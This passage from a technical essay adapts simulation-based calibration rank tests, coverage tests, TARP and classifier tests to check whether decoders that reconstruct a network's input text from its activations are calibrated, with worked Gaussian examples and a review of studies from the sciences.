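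The tester should draw the noise once for each pair and give the decoder the same noisy activation for all its samples. In the Gaussian example, drawing new noise for every sample would raise the samples' standard deviation from 0.447 to 0.6, and a correct decoder would again look underconfident.

Finally, testers may want to concentrate on cases that resemble the one they are auditing. Prangle and colleagues do this in approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) by testing only on the simulated data sets closest to the real observation. This restriction also usefully prevents the prior alone from passing the test, as it would if the test cases were drawn from all the simulations. Prangle and colleagues also remove each test case from the reference simulations before estimating its posterior.

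Testers can select pairs by their activation because the true texts among pairs with a given activation still follow the posterior. Selecting pairs by their text can make even a perfect decoder appear wrong. For example, if an auditor in the four-prompt world keeps only the pairs in which the user asked to hide a clause, the correct answer is always B, but a perfect decoder may give B a probability of only 20%. When the decoder receives noisy activations, the tester must also select on the noisy version, because the clean activation depends only on the text and selecting on it would partly select on the text.

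## Testing individual properties with rank statistics

Texts have no natural order, so the simplest way to compare a true input with a decoder's samples is to use one numerical property at a time, such as length. For each held-out activation, the tester sorts the true text and the samples from shortest to longest and records the true text's position. With a correct decoder, every position is equally likely. If the true texts fall near both ends too often, the samples vary too little in length.

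*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a standard check on statistical software. The check is usually called simulation-based calibration (SBC), though "rank test" is shorter. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) later corrected a common belief about what the test can detect, which is important for decoders.

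### The procedure

1. Take a held-out input *x*₀, run the target network on it, and add noise from the kernel to get the noisy activation *z*′.
2. Give *z*′ to the decoder and draw *M* independent samples, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ.
3. Choose a test quantity *t* and compute it for the true input and for every sample. It may depend on the activation as well as the text, so write it as *t*(*x*, *z*′).
4. Record the rank of the true input, which is the number of samples with a lower value of *t*. It lies between 0 and *M*.
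5. Repeat for *N* held-out pairs and compare the *N* ranks with a uniform distribution over 0 to *M*.

Calibration has to be judged from the pattern over many pairs. Talts and colleagues point out that a single pair shows very little, because a correct posterior sometimes misses the true value and one that is far too wide usually contains it.

The samples for each activation must be independent. Statisticians often have to discard most of their samples because their algorithms produce each sample by modifying the previous one. A decoder generates each sample from scratch, so its samples are independent unless the tester uses beam search (which keeps only the most probable continuations) or discards duplicates.

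The number of samples limits how far into the tails the test can detect errors. With 19 samples, each end rank covers about 5% of the distribution, so a decoder that is wrong only in the outermost 1% will look almost calibrated. Testing that region takes at least 99 samples per activation. Modrák and colleagues suggest that, for a fixed budget, the test usually works best when *M* and *N* are of the same order of magnitude.

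### Why a correct decoder gives uniform ranks

Drawing an input from the prior and then producing its noisy activation gives the same joint distribution as drawing the activation first and then an input from the posterior:

*p*(*x*) *p*(*z*′ | *x*) = *p*(*z*′) *p*(*x* | *z*′).

So once *z*′ is known, the true input is itself one draw from the posterior. A correct decoder draws its *M* samples independently from that same posterior. The *M* + 1 texts are then exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of anything. If no two of them have the same value of *t*, the true input is equally likely to occupy each position in the order, and

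*P*(rank = *k*) = 1/(*M* + 1) for *k* = 0, 1, …, *M*.

This holds for each activation separately, so it also holds on average over all of them.

Talts and colleagues prove the same result with an integral. Let *u* be the posterior probability that *t* is below its true value. Given *u*, the rank is binomial with *M* trials and success probability *u*. For a correct decoder, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, and averaging the binomial probabilities over *u* gives 1/(*M* + 1) for every rank.

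Both proofs assume only one thing about *t*, that no two texts tie on it, and a tester can break ties at random. A correct decoder therefore passes with any choice of *t*. But a wrong decoder can also give uniform ranks for a particular *t*. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which fits a statistical model of decision-making, found uniform ranks for its main parameters over 999 simulated data sets. It notes that the test would have missed any error in how the parameters vary together, as long as each one looked right by itself.

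### Reading the histogram

In the earlier Gaussian example, the correct posterior is centred on 0.8*z*′ with standard deviation 0.447. Let the test quantity be *x* itself, with *M* = 19 samples per activation and *N* = 400 pairs. There are 20 possible ranks, and a correct decoder should put about 20 cases in each, which is roughly the number per bar that Talts and colleagues recommend. A tester with 99 samples per activation could also get 20 bars by merging each run of five neighbouring ranks.

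A correct decoder's counts will vary around 20 cases per bar. Talts and colleagues draw a band from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile of the binomial distribution for one bar. Here the band runs from 10 to 32 cases. With 20 bars, a correct decoder has at least one bar outside the band in about 15% of tests, so a single bar outside it is weak evidence of a calibration error.

Now suppose the decoder has the right centre but half the right spread. The expected counts are about 75 in each of ranks 0 and 19, 25 in each of ranks 1 and 18, and 10 in each of the middle ranks. The histogram is U-shaped because the samples are too close together, so the truth often falls outside their range. An error this large would show up with just 40 pairs instead of 400, since the two end ranks together would hold about 15 cases instead of 4.

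Samples that are too spread out produce a hump in the middle of the histogram. If the samples are consistently too low, the true value ranks too high and the histogram slopes upward to the right. The input generator of Zhao and colleagues should show this slope when the test quantity is length, because its training loss favours short texts. These shapes are easy to read backwards. For example, *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* describes a U shape as a sign that the posterior is too wide, when it is a sign that the posterior is too narrow.

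A decoder with exactly the right spread can also produce a U shape if its centre is off by a random amount for each activation. If this error has a standard deviation of 0.775, the truth is typically twice as far from the centre as it should be, in units of the decoder's spread, and the expected histogram is identical to that of the half-spread decoder. Both decoders are overconfident, but widening the samples would properly fix only the half-spread one.

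A tester can also use the same held-out pairs to estimate roughly how large the error is. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a Gaussian posterior three times too narrow. They then measured how far the truth lay from the mean of the samples, in units of the samples' standard deviation. These distances had a standard deviation of 3.08 instead of 1. After they widened the samples by that factor, the 95% intervals contained the truth 95.1% of the time. A tester could widen a decoder's stated range of lengths in the same way, but rescaling the lengths would not produce any new texts.

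### Cumulative plots and p-values

The result of a histogram check can depend on the number of bars. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) plots the same 250 values twice. All the bars lie inside the band when there are 20, but not when there are 50.

Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a cumulative plot instead. For each rank *k*, it shows the share of cases with rank *k* or lower, minus the expected share (*k* + 1)/(*M* + 1). For the half-spread decoder, this curve rises to about 15 percentage points above zero at rank 1, crosses zero in the middle, and falls to 15 points below before returning to zero. To set the band around zero, they simulate many sets of uniform ranks and adjust the band's width until 95% of the simulated curves stay entirely inside it. In this example, the band would extend roughly 4 points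 either side of zero at rank 1.

Cumulative plots reveal small errors better than histograms do. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation for a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulated data sets. The histogram looked fine, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. However, shapes have different meanings in the two plots. A U in a histogram suggests overconfidence, while a U below the zero line in a cumulative difference plot means that the samples are too low.

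Some researchers summarize the ranks in one number. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) reports a statistic, based on the work of Säilynoja and colleagues, that is negative when the largest deviation is more extreme than 95% of those that chance would produce. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) gives p-values for four neural methods on a simulated falling feather. The p-value was 0.000033 for neural posterior estimation, the closest of the four to an activation decoder, and just under 0.009 for two others. Only neural ratio estimation, at 0.22, showed no clear sign of error.

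A p-value depends on both the size of an error and the number of test cases, so with enough test cases almost any real decoder will fail. An auditor needs to know the size and direction of the error, which the plots show more directly.

### Ties

Most numbers a tester can compute from a text will produce ties. Two texts can have the same length, and if the test quantity is whether a text contains a person's name (1 or 0), almost all texts are tied. Counting only the samples whose value is below the true text's then gives non-uniform ranks even for a correct decoder.

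Modrák and colleagues handle this by adding to the rank a random whole number between zero and the number of samples that tie with the truth, with each value equally likely. Suppose 12 of 19 samples contain no name and 7 do. If the true text has no name, nothing ranks below it and 12 samples tie, so its rank is a random whole number from 0 to 12. If the true text has a name, its rank is a random whole number from 12 to 19.

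Breaking ties by flipping a coin for each tied sample can make a correct decoder's ranks non-uniform. *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (Saad, Freer and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case in which every value is the same. The ranks then follow a binomial distribution instead of a uniform one. With 19 samples, ranks 9 and 10 would each come up 18% of the time instead of 5%, so the decoder would look underconfident.

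Saad and colleagues also study how the choice of ordering affects a test's ability to distinguish uniformly random strings of 16 binary digits from random strings with an odd number of ones. Sorting the strings in dictionary order barely helps, because the odd strings are spread evenly through that order. Sorting them by whether the number of ones is odd works well, even with only 256 observations and 65,536 possible strings. Similarly, ranking texts alphabetically would give a valid test, but it would probably miss most errors that anyone cares about.

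They prove that when two distributions differ, any ordering will reveal the difference if the tester draws enough samples per case. The proof assumes two fixed distributions, so it doesn't apply to a decoder, which has a different posterior for every activation. Errors on some activations can then cancel errors on others.

### Rare properties

The rank test has little power for rare yes/no properties. Suppose 1% of true inputs ask for something dangerous and the decoder never generates such a request. In 400 pairs, about 4 true inputs will have the property, and each gets the top rank because no sample matches it. The other 396 pairs are all ties, so their ranks are random and about 20 of them also get the top rank. The expected total is 23.8, compared with 20 for a calibrated decoder, and is well within the band of 10 to 32. Raising the excess to three standard deviations would take about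 4,700 pairs.

If the property is present in 10% of inputs, the same omission puts 58 cases in the top rank and is obvious. The best-guess decoder from the four-prompt world always returns the harmless prompt A for activation *a*, so it would fail in this way on the quantity "asks to hide something".

For rare properties, it is better to compare frequencies first. In the 1% example, 4 of the 400 true inputs have the property, but none of the 7,600 samples do, when a correct decoder would be expected to produce about 76. Samples from the same activation tend to be similar, so they are not 7,600 independent observations, but a complete absence would still be suspicious. This comparison does not show whether the decoder assigns the property to the right activations. Testing that requires a separate method, checking the decoder's stated probabilities for yes/no claims, which also suits decoders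 that write answers.

A continuous score can also help. If a classifier rates each text's harmfulness from 0 to 1, milder cases contribute to the ranks too, so the test no longer relies on a handful of positives.

### Choosing test quantities

| Test quantity | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Samples that are too short, too long or too similar in length | Wrong content |
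| Presence of a person's name | Names that the decoder leaves out or invents | The wrong name |
| Average log-probability per token under a reference language model | Text that is too generic, repetitive or garbled | A plausible text on the wrong subject |
| Harm score from a classifier | Harmful requests toned down or exaggerated | Anything that doesn't change the score |
| Re-encoding distance | Samples that fit the activation too loosely or too closely | Wrong proportions among texts that fit equally well |

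Some of these properties, such as length, need care. If the tester has cut every text at the token that supplied the activation, the text's length is just the position of that token. The test then measures how well the decoder infers that position, which may be of little interest.

The reference model is an ordinary language model that scores how typical a text is. Dividing the score by the number of tokens keeps it from mostly measuring length. This score would probably detect the repetitive text that Zhao and colleagues' decoder produced after its later training, because language models tend to assign high probability to repetition. The true inputs would then have unusually low scores compared with the samples.

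The test is valid even if the harm classifier is inaccurate, because the tester applies the same classifier to true and sampled texts. But the classifier's mistakes affect what a failure means. If it gives high scores to clumsy writing, for instance, a decoder that writes clumsily could fail even though its samples have the right amount of harmful content.

It is also useful to test quantities that combine properties. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior for two correlated parameters in which each parameter had the right distribution but the correlation was missing. The individual parameters passed, but their sum, difference and product failed fairly quickly. A decoder could similarly produce the right share of French texts and the right share of legal texts but almost never a French legal text. A score for "French and legal" would reveal this error, which separate scores for each property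 would miss.

### The decoder that returns the prior

Every quantity in the table except the last depends only on the text, so a decoder that ignores the activation, like the prior-only one in the four-prompt world, would pass on all of them. In the Gaussian example, a decoder that returns the prior always draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true input's rank by *x* is then uniform over 0 to 19, as it is for the correct decoder.

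Modrák and colleagues show that this limitation comes from the choice of test quantity, although many statisticians had attributed it to the rank test itself. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, for example, defines its strongest form of calibration using only quantities of the unknown parameter, so a method that returns the prior satisfies it. Modrák and colleagues prove that if a posterior is wrong in any way that matters, the rank test will detect the error for some quantity that uses both the unknown and the data.

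In the Gaussian cases, the truth tends to be higher than samples from the prior when *z*′ is positive and lower when *z*′ is negative. These errors cancel in the combined histogram, but they add up if the tester ranks by *x* when *z*′ is positive and by −*x* when it is negative. The average rank of the truth under the prior-returning decoder then rises from 9.5 to 13.6.

The tester could also make separate histograms for different groups of activations, as Prangle and colleagues do, but each would contain fewer cases. A quantity that depends on the activation uses all the cases, but it still gives only an average over the test set, which is why *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) describes the ordinary rank test as a global check. Testing the samples for one particular activation requires other methods.

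### The likelihood as a test quantity

Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood as the default quantity that depends on the data. For a decoder, this is *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the target network's activation for text *x* and *k* is the noise kernel. If the noise is normal with the same variance in every coordinate, the likelihood falls as the distance between *z*′ and *f*(*x*) grows, so ranking texts by likelihood is the same as ranking them by re-encoding distance from farthest to nearest. The full test in the example takes 400 forward passes for the true inputs and 7,600 for the samples.

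These are the expected results for the three Gaussian decoders:

| Decoder | Ranked by *x*: cases in each end rank | Ranked by *x*: cases in each of ranks 9 and 10 | Ranked by likelihood: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 9.5 |
| Half the right spread | 75 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Returns the prior | 20 | 20 | 15.3 |

The prior-returning decoder passes on *x* and fails badly on the likelihood. Its samples don't depend on the activation, so the true input usually fits the activation better than most of them do. The true input therefore has the top rank in about 77 of 400 cases instead of the expected 20. Ten pairs would often be enough to detect the failure. In a similar experiment with two parameters and three data points, Modrák and colleagues saw large discrepancies after "just a handful of simulations".

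The half-spread decoder fails in the opposite direction. Its samples fit the noisy activation better than they should, and the truth has rank 0 in about 98 cases. A decoder that always returned the text closest to the noisy activation would have excellent re-encoding scores but fail the rank test about as badly as possible. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use reinforcement learning that rewards similarity to the supplied activation, which pushes a decoder toward this behavior.

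The test works only if the tester adds noise to the activation. Without noise, the true input's distance is exactly zero, and no sample can be closer. In the Gaussian example, even a correct decoder would then put all 400 cases in rank 19. That pattern is even more extreme than the one for a decoder that ignores its input, so the tester might well mistake the correct decoder for one that does. With noise of standard deviation *σ* on each of the activation's 5,120 numbers, the true input's distance is about 72*σ*, and samples from a correct decoder lie at similar distances.

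This is a problem for existing decoders, most of which were trained on clean activations. They may fail on noisy activations only because they were not trained on them. A tester who wants to use the likelihood may have to retrain the decoder with noise first.

### Where the likelihood falls short

The likelihood is a poor check when the decoder ignores only a small part of the data. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that ignored one of three data points, and the likelihood reliably revealed the problem after about 20 simulations. When the posterior ignored one of 20 data points, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the problem relatively quickly.

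An activation decoder could easily have a flaw like this. For example, it might infer a text's topic from the activation but not use a direction that represents whether the user is lying. The other 5,119 dimensions would dominate the overall distance. A tester who suspects a direction *v* can rank texts by their fit along that direction alone, using −(*v* · (*z*′ − *f*(*x*)))². This is a valid test quantity, but the tester has to know which direction to examine.

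The likelihood also cannot distinguish between texts that produce the same activation. Prompts A and B in the four-prompt world always have the same likelihood, so a decoder passes whether it gives them 50% each or 95% and 5%. Such errors concern the prior, so the log-probability under the reference model is better for finding them. Similarly, in one of Modrák and colleagues' case studies, an algebra mistake in a statistical program distorted the prior, and the log-probability of the unknown under the prior revealed the mistake much sooner than the likelihood did.

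The two can be combined. Modrák and colleagues prove that one particular quantity, the correct posterior probability divided by the probability that the method under test assigns, exposes every possible error. They call it impractical because it requires the correct posterior. For activation decoders, though, it is closer to hand than in most applications. By Bayes' theorem, its logarithm is

log *p*(*x*) + log *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)) − log *q*(*x* | *z*′) − log *p*(*z*′).

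The last term is the same for every text with a given activation, so it doesn't affect the ranks and the tester can drop it. Re-encoding supplies the second term, and the decoder's own token probabilities supply the third. Only the prior *p*(*x*) is missing, and a language model trained on the same corpus can approximate it. Errors in that approximation make the test less sensitive, but a correct decoder still passes, as it would with any quantity. Nobody seems to have tried this quantity on a decoder, but it looks like the most promising single one when the tester has access to the decoder's probabilities.

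How reassuring a pass is depends on which errors are plausible. Modrák and colleagues built an incorrect posterior that passed on every individual parameter because its errors on one half of the data canceled those on the other half. Building it took careful work, and they could not find a realistic programming mistake that would go undetected when a few well-chosen quantities were tested. This is somewhat reassuring, but their experience is mostly with bugs in hand-written models. A neural decoder may instead have learned thousands of small errors, and there is less reason to expect tests of a handful of quantities to detect them all.

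### Testing several quantities

Each additional quantity tested gives a correct decoder another chance to fail by luck. If a tester checks five independent quantities at the 5% level, a correct decoder will fail at least one test 23% of the time. With 20 quantities, this rises to 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of five quantities is tested at 1%. This makes each test less sensitive. For an 80% chance of detecting a given error with an approximately normal test statistic, five quantities require about 50% more held-out pairs than one, and 20 quantities require about 90% more. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the quantities overlap, as length and total log-probability do. Modrák and colleagues report that related quantities often deviate together in practice, which makes the correction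 less urgent, but they don't offer a formula for how much less.

*Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) handles the same problem for unknowns with many coordinates by running the rank test on two summaries of the whole unknown, one measuring its overall scale and the other its sparsity. Testing every coordinate would require a heavy correction for multiple tests and would still miss errors in how the coordinates vary together. For text, a similarly short list might contain the likelihood, the reference model's log-probability, and one or two quantities chosen for the audit, such as a harm score.

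The tester should write this list down before looking at any results. They can explore further quantities afterwards, but must confirm any findings on fresh held-out pairs. Decoders are fast, so testing the extra pairs is usually practical.

Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, train a classifier to distinguish true parameters from sampled ones, given the data, so that they don't have to choose test quantities by hand. They convert the classifier's accuracy into a measure of how far the two distributions differ, and report that this usually detects errors more readily than the rank test. For a decoder, the classifier would receive an activation and a text and predict whether the text was the real input. It could detect differences that nobody thought to test for, but it might need many more pairs for training. If it finds no difference, it may be too weak to detect one.

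## Testing whole inputs with coverage

Rank tests on chosen properties can miss errors that those properties don't reflect. A coverage test treats the input as a whole. The tester uses the decoder's probabilities to pick a set of texts that should contain the true input 90% of the time, then counts how often it does. Different ways of picking the set are sensitive to different errors.

### Highest-density sets

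Many sets of texts have a total probability of 90% under the decoder. The usual choice is the smallest, built by adding texts from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to 90%. Statisticians call this the highest-density set. Expected coverage is the share of held-out pairs whose true input falls inside this set, where "expected" means averaged over activations.

In the sciences, these sets often take a lot of computation to find. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, searched for them on a grid of parameter values, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Some newer samplers generate each value by solving a differential equation, and calculating the probability of any value requires solving another (Amerio, 2026, *GenSBI*). Decoders that generate text one token at a time have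 neither problem. A single pass over any text gives its log-probability, log *q*(*x* | *z*′).

The tester doesn't have to list the texts in the set either. If the decoder draws 99 samples for a noisy activation, the true input lies in the estimated 90% set when fewer than 90 of those samples are more probable than it is. Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2026) use nearly the same shortcut for time-series models in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*. They sort the samples by density, keep the top 90%, and check whether the true value's density is at least as high as the lowest one kept. A decoder already computes the samples' probabilities while writing them, so the only extra work for 400 held-out pairs is 400 passes over the true texts.

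This is the rank test from the previous section with log *q*(*x* | *z*′) as the test quantity, and Deistler and colleagues describe expected coverage as a special case of that test. If the decoder too often assigns the true input a lower probability than its samples, its sets are too small and it is overconfident. A decoder that returns the prior still passes, because its sets are the same for every activation and have the correct coverage over the corpus.

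As before, the tester needs to break ties at random, because counting whole sets would make a correct decoder look underconfident. In the four-prompt world, the smallest set with at least 50% probability for activation *a* contains only prompt A, which is the true prompt 80% of the time. Counting whole sets would therefore give 80% coverage for *a* where the tester expects 50%.

### How many pairs the test needs

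In the Gaussian example, the decoder with half the right spread has a 90% interval of 0.8*z*′ ± 0.37 instead of ± 0.74. This narrower interval contains the true value about 59% of the time. The decoder's 50% interval has 26% coverage, and its 99% interval has 80% coverage.

The standard error of a measured coverage depends on the number of independent held-out pairs. For a correct decoder, it is:

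| Held-out pairs | 50% set | 90% set | 99% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Twenty pairs would usually be enough to detect a drop in coverage from 90% to 59%, but smaller errors take many more. If the 90% sets actually cover 87%, the tester needs about 850 pairs for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The small standard errors for the 99% set are slightly misleading, because a correct decoder would miss only about 4 times in 400 pairs, and 3 or 6 misses would support much the same conclusion.

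### Why long texts blunt the test

The log-probability of a long text depends mostly on its length and how ordinary its wording is. Suppose tokens are roughly independent and each contributes −2 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Texts of 64 tokens then have an average log-probability of −128, with a standard deviation of 20. If the length also varies with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, the overall standard deviation rises to about 45, and length accounts for 80% of the variance.

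This variation can easily hide an error in content. For example, a decoder that gave the right name a tenth of the probability of a wrong one might make true texts 2.3 nats less probable relative to the samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting this flaw, a test on the average rank would need about 600 pairs if the texts were equal in length, but about 3,100 with the varying lengths above.

Length can also make a failed coverage test hard to interpret. The generator from Zhao and colleagues probably produces samples that are too short. Because shorter texts are more probable, it would look overconfident even if the content of its samples varied by the right amount.

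One remedy is to add up the log-probabilities of only the last 32 tokens of each text, or to divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens. The result no longer corresponds to a highest-density set, but it is still a valid rank test. The sets are used only for testing. In the example, a 90% set would contain more than 10⁵⁵ texts, too many for an auditor to read.

Leonte and colleagues propose a check that seems better suited to text. Their method builds a posterior one parameter at a time, much as a decoder builds a text one token at a time. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the whole posterior is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token therefore adds up to 6.4 nats over 64 tokens. They warn that overconfidence at some steps can cancel underconfidence at others and make the overall coverage look good. They therefore test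 each step separately, given the true values from the earlier steps.

For a decoder, the tester would supply the noisy activation and the true text up to some token, then get the decoder's distribution for the next token. The tester would add up the probabilities of every token ranked above the true one, plus a random fraction of the true token's own probability. If the decoder is calibrated, this total should be uniform between 0 and 1. The test requires no sampling, and one pass covers every position in the text. The tester can group results by position or by the preceding words, but not by the true next token, because that would select on the answer. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the standard errors should come from the variation between texts.

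### Random reference points

Instead of starting from the most probable text, a tester can build sets around an arbitrary one. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, call their version Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, or TARP. It requires only samples and a way to measure distance:

1. Choose a reference point *r* for each held-out activation.
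2. Measure the distance from *r* to the true input and to each sample.
3. Record the share of samples that lie closer to *r* than the true input does.
4. Over many pairs, compare these shares with a uniform distribution.

As Thiele notes, this is another ranking, by distance from a random point. Its advantage over highest-density sets is a theorem by Lemos and colleagues, which shows that the estimated posterior equals the true one if coverage is correct at every level, for every rule that assigns a reference point to each observation. The proof assumes that both densities are continuous and that the estimate has nonzero density wherever the true posterior does. It shrinks the region around the reference point *r* until coverage depends only on the density at that point. The same reasoning seems to carry over to text if the distance is zero only between identical texts, since a small enough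 region then contains just one text.

No real test can meet the "every rule" condition, because the tester tries only a limited number of reference points, and with 99 samples the smallest region examined still holds about 1% of the decoder's probability. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) therefore states the guarantee only for "sufficiently rich" choices of reference points.

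Still, the random points can reveal errors that highest-density sets miss. Lemos and colleagues constructed a Gaussian posterior that had perfect highest-density coverage even though its bias grew with the true value's distance from zero. TARP detected the bias. They also reconstructed 256-pixel images of distant galaxies, using 500 simulations and 1,000 posterior samples for each. An exact sampler passed, and one that used a common approximation failed.

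The reference points should depend on the activation. In another experiment, Lemos and colleagues tested an estimator that always returned the prior, even though each observation contained 50 precise measurements. The estimator passed when they drew the reference points without using the data, but clearly failed when they set each one to the first measurement plus a random number between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, putting the reference point at *z*′ makes TARP identical to ranking by likelihood, a test that the prior-returning decoder failed badly.

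For text, a natural reference point is the training text whose activation is closest to *z*′. As with selecting pairs, the tester should use the noisy activation, not the clean one, and must never derive the reference point from the true text.

### Reading the curve

TARP results usually appear as a plot of measured coverage against the stated level, with a diagonal line for a correct posterior. Overconfidence looks different here than in a plot for highest-density sets. When the samples are too close together, the true input tends to be either closer to the reference point than nearly all of them or farther away than nearly all of them. These are the results for the Gaussian decoder with half the right spread, when the reference points are far away:

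| Stated level | Coverage of highest-density sets | Coverage of TARP regions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 26% |
| 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 90% | 59% | 74% |

The TARP curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) applies the rule that a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence and a curve above it means underconfidence. That rule is correct for highest-density sets, but with TARP it would make this decoder look underconfident at low levels. The paper's curve stays close to the diagonal, so the mistake probably does no harm there. The pseudocode by Lemos and colleagues for the highest-density test also counts samples with a lower density than the truth, although their definition requires a higher one. Following the pseudocode would make an overconfident posterior look underconfident.

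Single-number summaries are no easier to compare. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* reports the average absolute gap between the curve and the diagonal. For the half-spread decoder, this gap is about 20 points with highest-density sets but about 10 points with distant TARP reference points.

### What a text distance can see

Lemos and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they replaced straight-line distance with the sum of the differences along each coordinate. This is somewhat reassuring for numerical parameters, but different measures of distance between texts can disagree much more than those two did. A tester would probably use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The test then checks the distribution of those vectors, so it will mostly check topics if the embedding mostly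 reflects topic.

Prompts A and B in the four-prompt world are both about summarizing a contract, so an embedding may place them close together. With only four prompts this wouldn't matter, because ranks ignore the size of a difference. But real samples also differ in wording, length, language and subject, and these differences could hide the effect of one clause about hiding a penalty. They may also hide the effects of negations, numbers and names.

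Repeating TARP with several distances therefore makes sense. Edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, is sensitive to exact wording. The distance between the two texts' activations at another layer of the target network reflects differences that the network represents. An auditor could also choose reference texts that ask the model to conceal something. The distance to these texts then acts as a rough score for concealment, and the test becomes another rank test on a chosen property.

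### Training a classifier to find the truth

A classifier like the one Yao and Domke use can learn what to compare instead. The tester trains it on some of the held-out activations, each paired once with the true text and once with a sample from the decoder, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the decoder is correct, no classifier can do better than 50% in the long run.

The best achievable accuracy is ½ + ½*D*, where *D* is the total variation distance between the decoder's distribution and the posterior, averaged over activations. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. An accuracy of 60% on fresh pairs therefore implies an average difference of at least 20 percentage points, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier is too weak to detect a difference. A classifier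 that can't see the activation will also pass a decoder that returns the prior. Leonte and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifier tests were sensitive to their settings and sometimes disagreed with other tests.

The tester could check whether the classifier can detect a known error by replacing a tenth of the samples with texts drawn for other activations. If the accuracy doesn't rise, 50% accuracy on the original samples is very weak evidence that the tool is calibrated.

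High classifier accuracy can also be misleading, because the classifier might recognize samples by details an auditor wouldn't care about, such as a missing end marker or an odd line break. Small errors also add up over the tokens, so a good enough classifier could probably identify most long samples from any real decoder.

The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show whether the decoder's spread is too narrow or too wide. In the Gaussian example, the best possible classifier is right 66% of the time whether the decoder has half or twice the right spread. The decoder's 90% intervals contain the truth 59% of the time with half the right spread and 99.9% of the time with twice the right spread. Hermans and colleagues use a similar pair of posteriors to argue that scientists should measure coverage alongside any classifier score.

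### How often scientific samplers were overconfident

Hermans and colleagues ran the largest coverage study discussed here. They used seven benchmarks, each with at most three unknown parameters: an artificial problem with four random points, particle collisions, the spread of an epidemic, a queue, predator and prey populations, streams of stars, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes.

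They tested seven algorithms. Two were amortized: neural posterior estimation, which is the most similar of the seven to an activation decoder, and neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier to recognize matching pairs of parameters and data. The other five work on one observation at a time. Three of these are sequential neural methods, in which early results guide later simulations, and two are forms of approximate Bayesian computation. The training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

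For each amortized method and budget, the researchers trained five networks and measured coverage on 100,000 unseen pairs for most benchmarks and at least 5,000 for the rest. For the other methods, they had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 observations. This took about 2,800 processor-days per method, compared with 200 for an amortized one, and required too much computation for the two astronomy benchmarks.

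Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence was generally worse with small budgets and with methods that work on one observation at a time, and large budgets did not reliably remove it. The paper presents curves and gives no overall rate. Approximate Bayesian computation was also sometimes overconfident, even though the researchers gave it the complete data and its tolerance for near matches might seem to guarantee overly broad results.

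They also combined five networks into an ensemble by averaging their posteriors. When they trained the networks separately on the same data, the ensemble's coverage was consistently higher than the average for a single network, and in another experiment it kept rising as they added networks. Some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the data was less reliable, perhaps because each network was then trained on fewer distinct examples.

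Hermans and colleagues call an estimator conservative if its expected coverage is at least the stated level. They argue that scientists should prefer to err this way, since wrongly excluding a plausible value can mislead research, while failing to exclude an implausible one does much less harm. An auditor has similar reasons to prefer a decoder that is slightly too broad. But the prior is also conservative by this definition, so the auditor should report how much the decoder's held-out loss improves on the prior's.

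These results apply only roughly to decoders. A decoder may train on millions of pairs, but its output is far more complicated than three numbers. Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse behaviour in higher dimensions.

More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. Amerio tested samplers based on flow matching and diffusion. On standard benchmarks, classifiers could barely distinguish their samples from the correct posterior, with average scores between 0.50 and 0.56, and coverage was good in every configuration tested. Thiele's 2026 review nevertheless names training on limited simulations as the most important unsolved problem for astrophysics. Leonte and colleagues found that ordinary ratio estimation could misplace the most likely parameter values. Splitting the problem into simpler steps improved the results, but the new method still benefited from a correction after training.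 So a decoder's calibration probably depends a good deal on its training data, and a good result for one decoder is weak evidence about another.

### Repairs and their costs

The right repair depends on the cause, which coverage alone may not reveal. Of the previous section's two Gaussian decoders with identical rank histograms, one has half the right spread and the other has a centre that is off at random. Both have 90% intervals that contain the truth 59% of the time, and they respond differently to the same repairs:

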